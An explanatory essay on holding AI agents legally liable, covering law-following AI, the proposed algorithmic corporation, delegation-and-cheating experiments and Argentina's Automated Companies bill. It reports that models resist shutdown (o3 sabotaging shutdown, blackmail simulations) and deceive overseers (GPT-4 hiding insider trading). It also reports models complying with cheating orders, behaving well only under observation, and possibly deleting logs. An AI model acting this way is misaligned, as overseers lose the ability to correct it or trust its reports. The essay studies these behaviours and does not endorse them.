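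Some other proposals don't involve a penalty. If an insurer's agent misled a family into settling a $60,000 claim for $6,000, the family could cancel the settlement. Agents could also refuse to deal with other agents that can't prove they passed a test, or chips could be designed not to run uncertified agents. A certificate would be less useful if it covered only the model, because the insurer writes the fleet's instructions for handling claims.

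### How often people and machines cheat on request

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., *Nature*, 2025) examines the value of refusal through 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and reported it, earning more money for higher reports.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. That fell to about 75% when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow, where cheating meant writing a rule such as "report a six every time". It fell to between 12% and 16% when they only had to choose a goal for the machine, on a scale from accuracy to profit.

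In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. They didn't always ask the machines to cheat more than they asked the people. But roughly 40% of the human agents obeyed instructions to cheat fully in the die task, compared with over 90% of the machines. In a task about reporting income for tax, the figures were roughly 25% and 60%. Telling a model specifically not to cheat at the task worked better than a general reminder about ethics, but usually didn't stop all the cheating.

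These games involved small sums, and no participant risked losing a job by refusing, so real handlers might obey more often. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were from 2023 and 2024, and their compliance rates may not apply to current models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were much newer, but OpenAI was running them without their usual safeguards, so that incident doesn't show how often an ordinary claims product would refuse.

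The result about goals is more likely to last, because it concerns people. An executive can cause fraud without ordering it, by telling the fleet to cut payouts by 10% and not asking how. A law-following agent would have to notice that it can't meet this target lawfully and tell someone, instead of meeting it anyway.

An executive whose explicit order is refused can keep rewording it and trying it on fresh copies of the agent. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 92%.

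If the agent's refusals were recorded, a prosecutor who found 49 refused versions of the same order would have excellent evidence of what the executive intended. The insurer has little reason to keep such a record, so a legislature would probably have to require it. The legislature might also require the vendor to report repeated attempts.

Hernandez Delgado also warns that agents may obey the law only while they appear to be under observation. If an agent can recognise a test, passing one gives a regulator little evidence of how it will handle real claims. Some tests could use copies of old claims in the fleet's normal queue, so that the agent couldn't easily tell them apart from new ones.

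### A corporation run by AI agents

Law-following AI takes the place of a human handler who refuses to break the law, but it gives a court nothing to take from the agent as a penalty. Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. They intend it to link each act to a human owner and to create a lasting AI-run unit that the law can penalise directly.

An A-corp would be a legal person, like an ordinary company, so it could own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. AI agents would run it, but people would own it, and their names would appear in a public record. In the running example, the insurer's owners might set up a claims corporation with $1 million in cash and prepaid computing time.

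The owners would give an AI manager a master key, a secret code that proves it can act for the corporation. The manager could then issue limited certificates to other agents. One certificate might let an agent read files but not pay anyone, while another might allow payments of up to $5,000. Before accepting a payment instruction, a bank would check the agent's certificate against a public registry, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine. The bank would reject a $50,000 payment from an agent with a $5,000 limit.

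Whatever an agent did with a valid certificate would count as the corporation's act. The corporation couldn't claim that the agent had gone beyond its role, so a court wouldn't have to work out the scope of the agent's employment. The certificates would also link each payment to whoever authorised it.

This works well for contracts and payments, where the other side can insist on seeing a certificate, but less well for computer break-ins, where the agent won't necessarily present one. Under the proposal, an A-corp has legally done nothing unless an agent used its certificate. Arbel and colleagues recognise that strangers harmed in accidents never get to check whom they are dealing with, that some agents will lie, and that some customers prefer not to ask. They would eventually require agents to register before acting in public, and require businesses to check. Investigators would still need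 other evidence to connect an unregistered agent to its user.

Arbel and colleagues call the next step the resource constraint thesis. Almost any goal takes resources, and an AI agent can't run without computing power. If a court takes the A-corp's money, the A-corp's agents can do less of whatever they are trying to do. They should therefore avoid acts that would lead to damages, even if they don't care about the law.

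The same pressure is supposed to sort agents into units with shared goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine one copy of Claude trying to book a flight to Istanbul and another trying to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it won't let the other spend freely, but it might let it research taxis to the airport and give it more power only as trust grows. If the manager trusts the wrong agents, those agents may waste the money or commit crimes in the A-corp's name. Over time, badly organised A-corps would run out of resources, leaving the coherent ones.

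### Whether losing money would matter to the agents

The copy that rejects the house-fire claim stops running the same morning. Two years later, a court might order the claims corporation to pay. That penalty can deter the copy only if it cares in advance about money that other copies will use. Arbel and colleagues accept that agents may differ on this. An agent that wants claimants to be helped might be glad for any copy to do it, while one that wants to help them itself gains nothing from money spent after it stops running.

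Their answer is that short-lived copies don't have to care, because a longer-lived manager will restrict and monitor them. This is plausible, but the manager would then have the same job the insurer had with its human handlers. It would have better logs, but it would also have to care about a judgment two years away. It might not if its instructions reward closing claims this quarter or the vendor replaces the model every six months. The human manager who cancelled the fleet's tests for a bonus also ignored long-term consequences, but a regulator could ban that manager from the industry.

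Owners can also undo the penalty. If a court takes $100,000 from the claims corporation, the owners may put in another $100,000 the next day because they still need claims handled. The agents then have as much money and computing power as before. The owners have lost $100,000 and have a good reason to fix the fleet, but ordinary enterprise liability would have given them the same reason.

The penalty would affect the agents only if the owners then left them short of resources. Arbel and colleagues also note that owners might take profits as dividends, and suggest that owners could instead let agents pursue their own goals with some of the assets. An agent with such an allowance would have something to lose, but it would also have interests that might conflict with the insurer's, which is Kolt's objection to training agents to value their own resources.

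Selection would probably be too slow to fill the gap when failures are rare. Suppose 1,000 A-corps each have a 1% chance a year of a failure that bankrupts them, and another 1,000 each have a 2% chance. After ten years, about 904 of the safer ones and 817 of the riskier ones are left, so the safer group's share has risen only from 50% to about 53%.

Selection also rewards profit, lawful or not. If victims collect for only one loss in ten, a claims corporation that skips the $30,000 tests again makes $10,000 a year more than one that buys them. An A-corp could be coherent, respond sensibly to its liability, and still harm people whenever doing so is profitable.

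### Experiments with threatened penalties

Arbel and colleagues' argument requires only that AI agents behave as if they have goals, and adjust when an obstacle makes one route less favorable. They don't claim that agents feel fear or want money for its own sake. They point out that even *E. coli* change direction in response to nutrients and toxins. They also put a simulation online in which visitors can change the legal payoffs and watch language models respond, but they report no results from it in their article.

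An older experiment gives some support. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 run a simulated share portfolio and gave it a tip about a coming merger. GPT-4 had been warned that insider trading was forbidden, but it usually traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. It traded on the tip less often when the prompt made getting caught seem more likely.

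This is weak evidence that fines would work, because the model lost nothing and was responding only to a description of the risk, which may also have hinted that it shouldn't trade. A better test would give an agent a budget it needed for later tasks, vary only the size of the fine, and measure whether the agent stopped breaking the rule at about the point where breaking it was no longer profitable.

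Threats can also make agents evasive. In initial experiments, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Arbel and colleagues cite other simulations in which models attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Such an agent might respond to the threat of a fine by deleting a log instead of reading the claim more carefully. Human handlers sometimes hide their mistakes too, but a manager agent with a master key could hide mistakes across the department.

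### Whether the proposals would protect companies

Some critics object to placing any duty or penalty on software. Ferguson, the FTC chair, compares agents to tools, and Desai and Riedl would keep responsibility with people and the companies that deploy the agents. They worry, with good reason, that a company could respond to a wrongful rejection by announcing that it has punished the agent.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that duties on agents would add to the duties of the agents' makers and users, not replace them. If a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, they argue, the law could reasonably require it to do so. The example is a good argument for safer knives, but a legislature could require manufacturers to make the blades retract without imposing a duty on the knife itself.

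The A-corp is a more serious threat to company liability because Arbel and colleagues would normally give its owners limited liability, so they could lose only what they invested. Like a subsidiary with few assets, a claims corporation with $1 million could leave claimants $19 million short if it alone were liable for a $20 million failure.

Arbel and colleagues say that courts could make owners pay if they give an A-corp too little money, mix its assets with their own or use it for fraud. Owners would also be liable if they order a wrong or carelessly create a harmful system. The paper argues that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps. That argument weakens once registration is compulsory, as Arbel and colleagues think it eventually should be, because people would then need no encouragement. They are willing to reconsider limited liability if it works badly. Requiring an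 A-corp to hold enough capital or insurance from the start would protect victims sooner.

### Crime and power

LoPucki (2018) argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that companies controlled only by algorithms would do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over companies run by people would be greatest. Legal personhood would help them hide that algorithms control them while they trade and build up wealth. If one country tightened its rules, they could move to another, since governments compete to attract companies.

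Arbel and colleagues reply that their version has named human owners, and that governments could deny unregistered agents access to American markets and computing power. These measures would make crime harder for agents that need to rent large amounts of computing power, but would do less against a criminal who ran a downloaded model on private machines or paid a penniless person to register as the owner.

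An AI agent might also behave well only until it was rich enough to stop. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts could see and confiscate an A-corp's assets, whereas an agent without an A-corp might acquire resources in secret. They also expect A-corps that profit from trade to help stop one that turns against the legal order. That depends on the A-corps having different interests, but many might run on the same model and share a hidden flaw.

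Even law-abiding A-corps might come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues propose taxing them and redistributing the money, and point out that people would keep the vote. But rich companies already influence the laws that govern them, and very rich A-corps might not be any easier for voters to control.

### Argentina's automated companies

This argument became a practical one on 29 May 2026, when Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, describes the dispute that followed. President Javier Milei defended the idea in the *Financial Times*. Days later the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked it, warning that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems.

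Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that software helps to govern, usually through votes recorded on a blockchain. Argentina's bill would go further by letting AI agents take over management.

Article 14 of the bill would require an automated company to declare its automation in its charter, include "Automatizada" in its name, and use its assets to pay for harm that its AI agents cause. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib support the liability rule but criticise the bill for leaving out a registry of agents, digital keys and disclosure of the company's real owners. They think these measures would answer Harari, because AI agents will enter the economy anyway and the law should at least make it possible to find them. They are arguing for their own proposal, but the bill does lack these measures.

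A policyholder with a rejection letter from an automated insurer would know which company to sue. If an unknown agent deleted a business's files, the business might not know whom to sue, because a word in a company's name doesn't connect that company to the agent. A registry could identify the company if the agent had used its key, but the business would recover its losses only if the company had enough money or the owners had to pay the rest.
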